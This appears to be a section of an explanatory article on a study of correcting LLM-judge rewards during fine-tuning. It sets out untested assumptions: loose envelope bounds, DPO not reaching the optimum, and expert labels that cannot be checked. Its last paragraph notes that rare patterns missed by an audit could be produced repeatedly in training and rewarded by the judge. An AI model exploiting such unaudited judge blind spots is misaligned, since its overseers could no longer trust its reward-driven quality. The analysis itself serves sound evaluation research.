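### Assumptions that remain untested

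The envelope's guarantee requires both the true quality and the corrected reward to lie within the chosen distance of the judge's scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues say this typically can't be verified. With scores on a fixed scale, a developer can set $M$ and $S$ high enough to include every possible reward, and the values in both experiments are that high. The assumption then holds automatically, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about quality.

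The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective, but the clinical experiment used a limited number of DPO updates, which may not reach it. A developer can test whether a correction works on unlabelled replies by labelling some of them. Testing whether the experts are right is harder, because their labels are the standard for judging everything else.

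An audit also can't rule out patterns that it never sampled. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 replies, its rate is probably below 0.075%. A run of 300 steps with 256 replies each could still produce it more than 50 times, and the judge might reward it each time.
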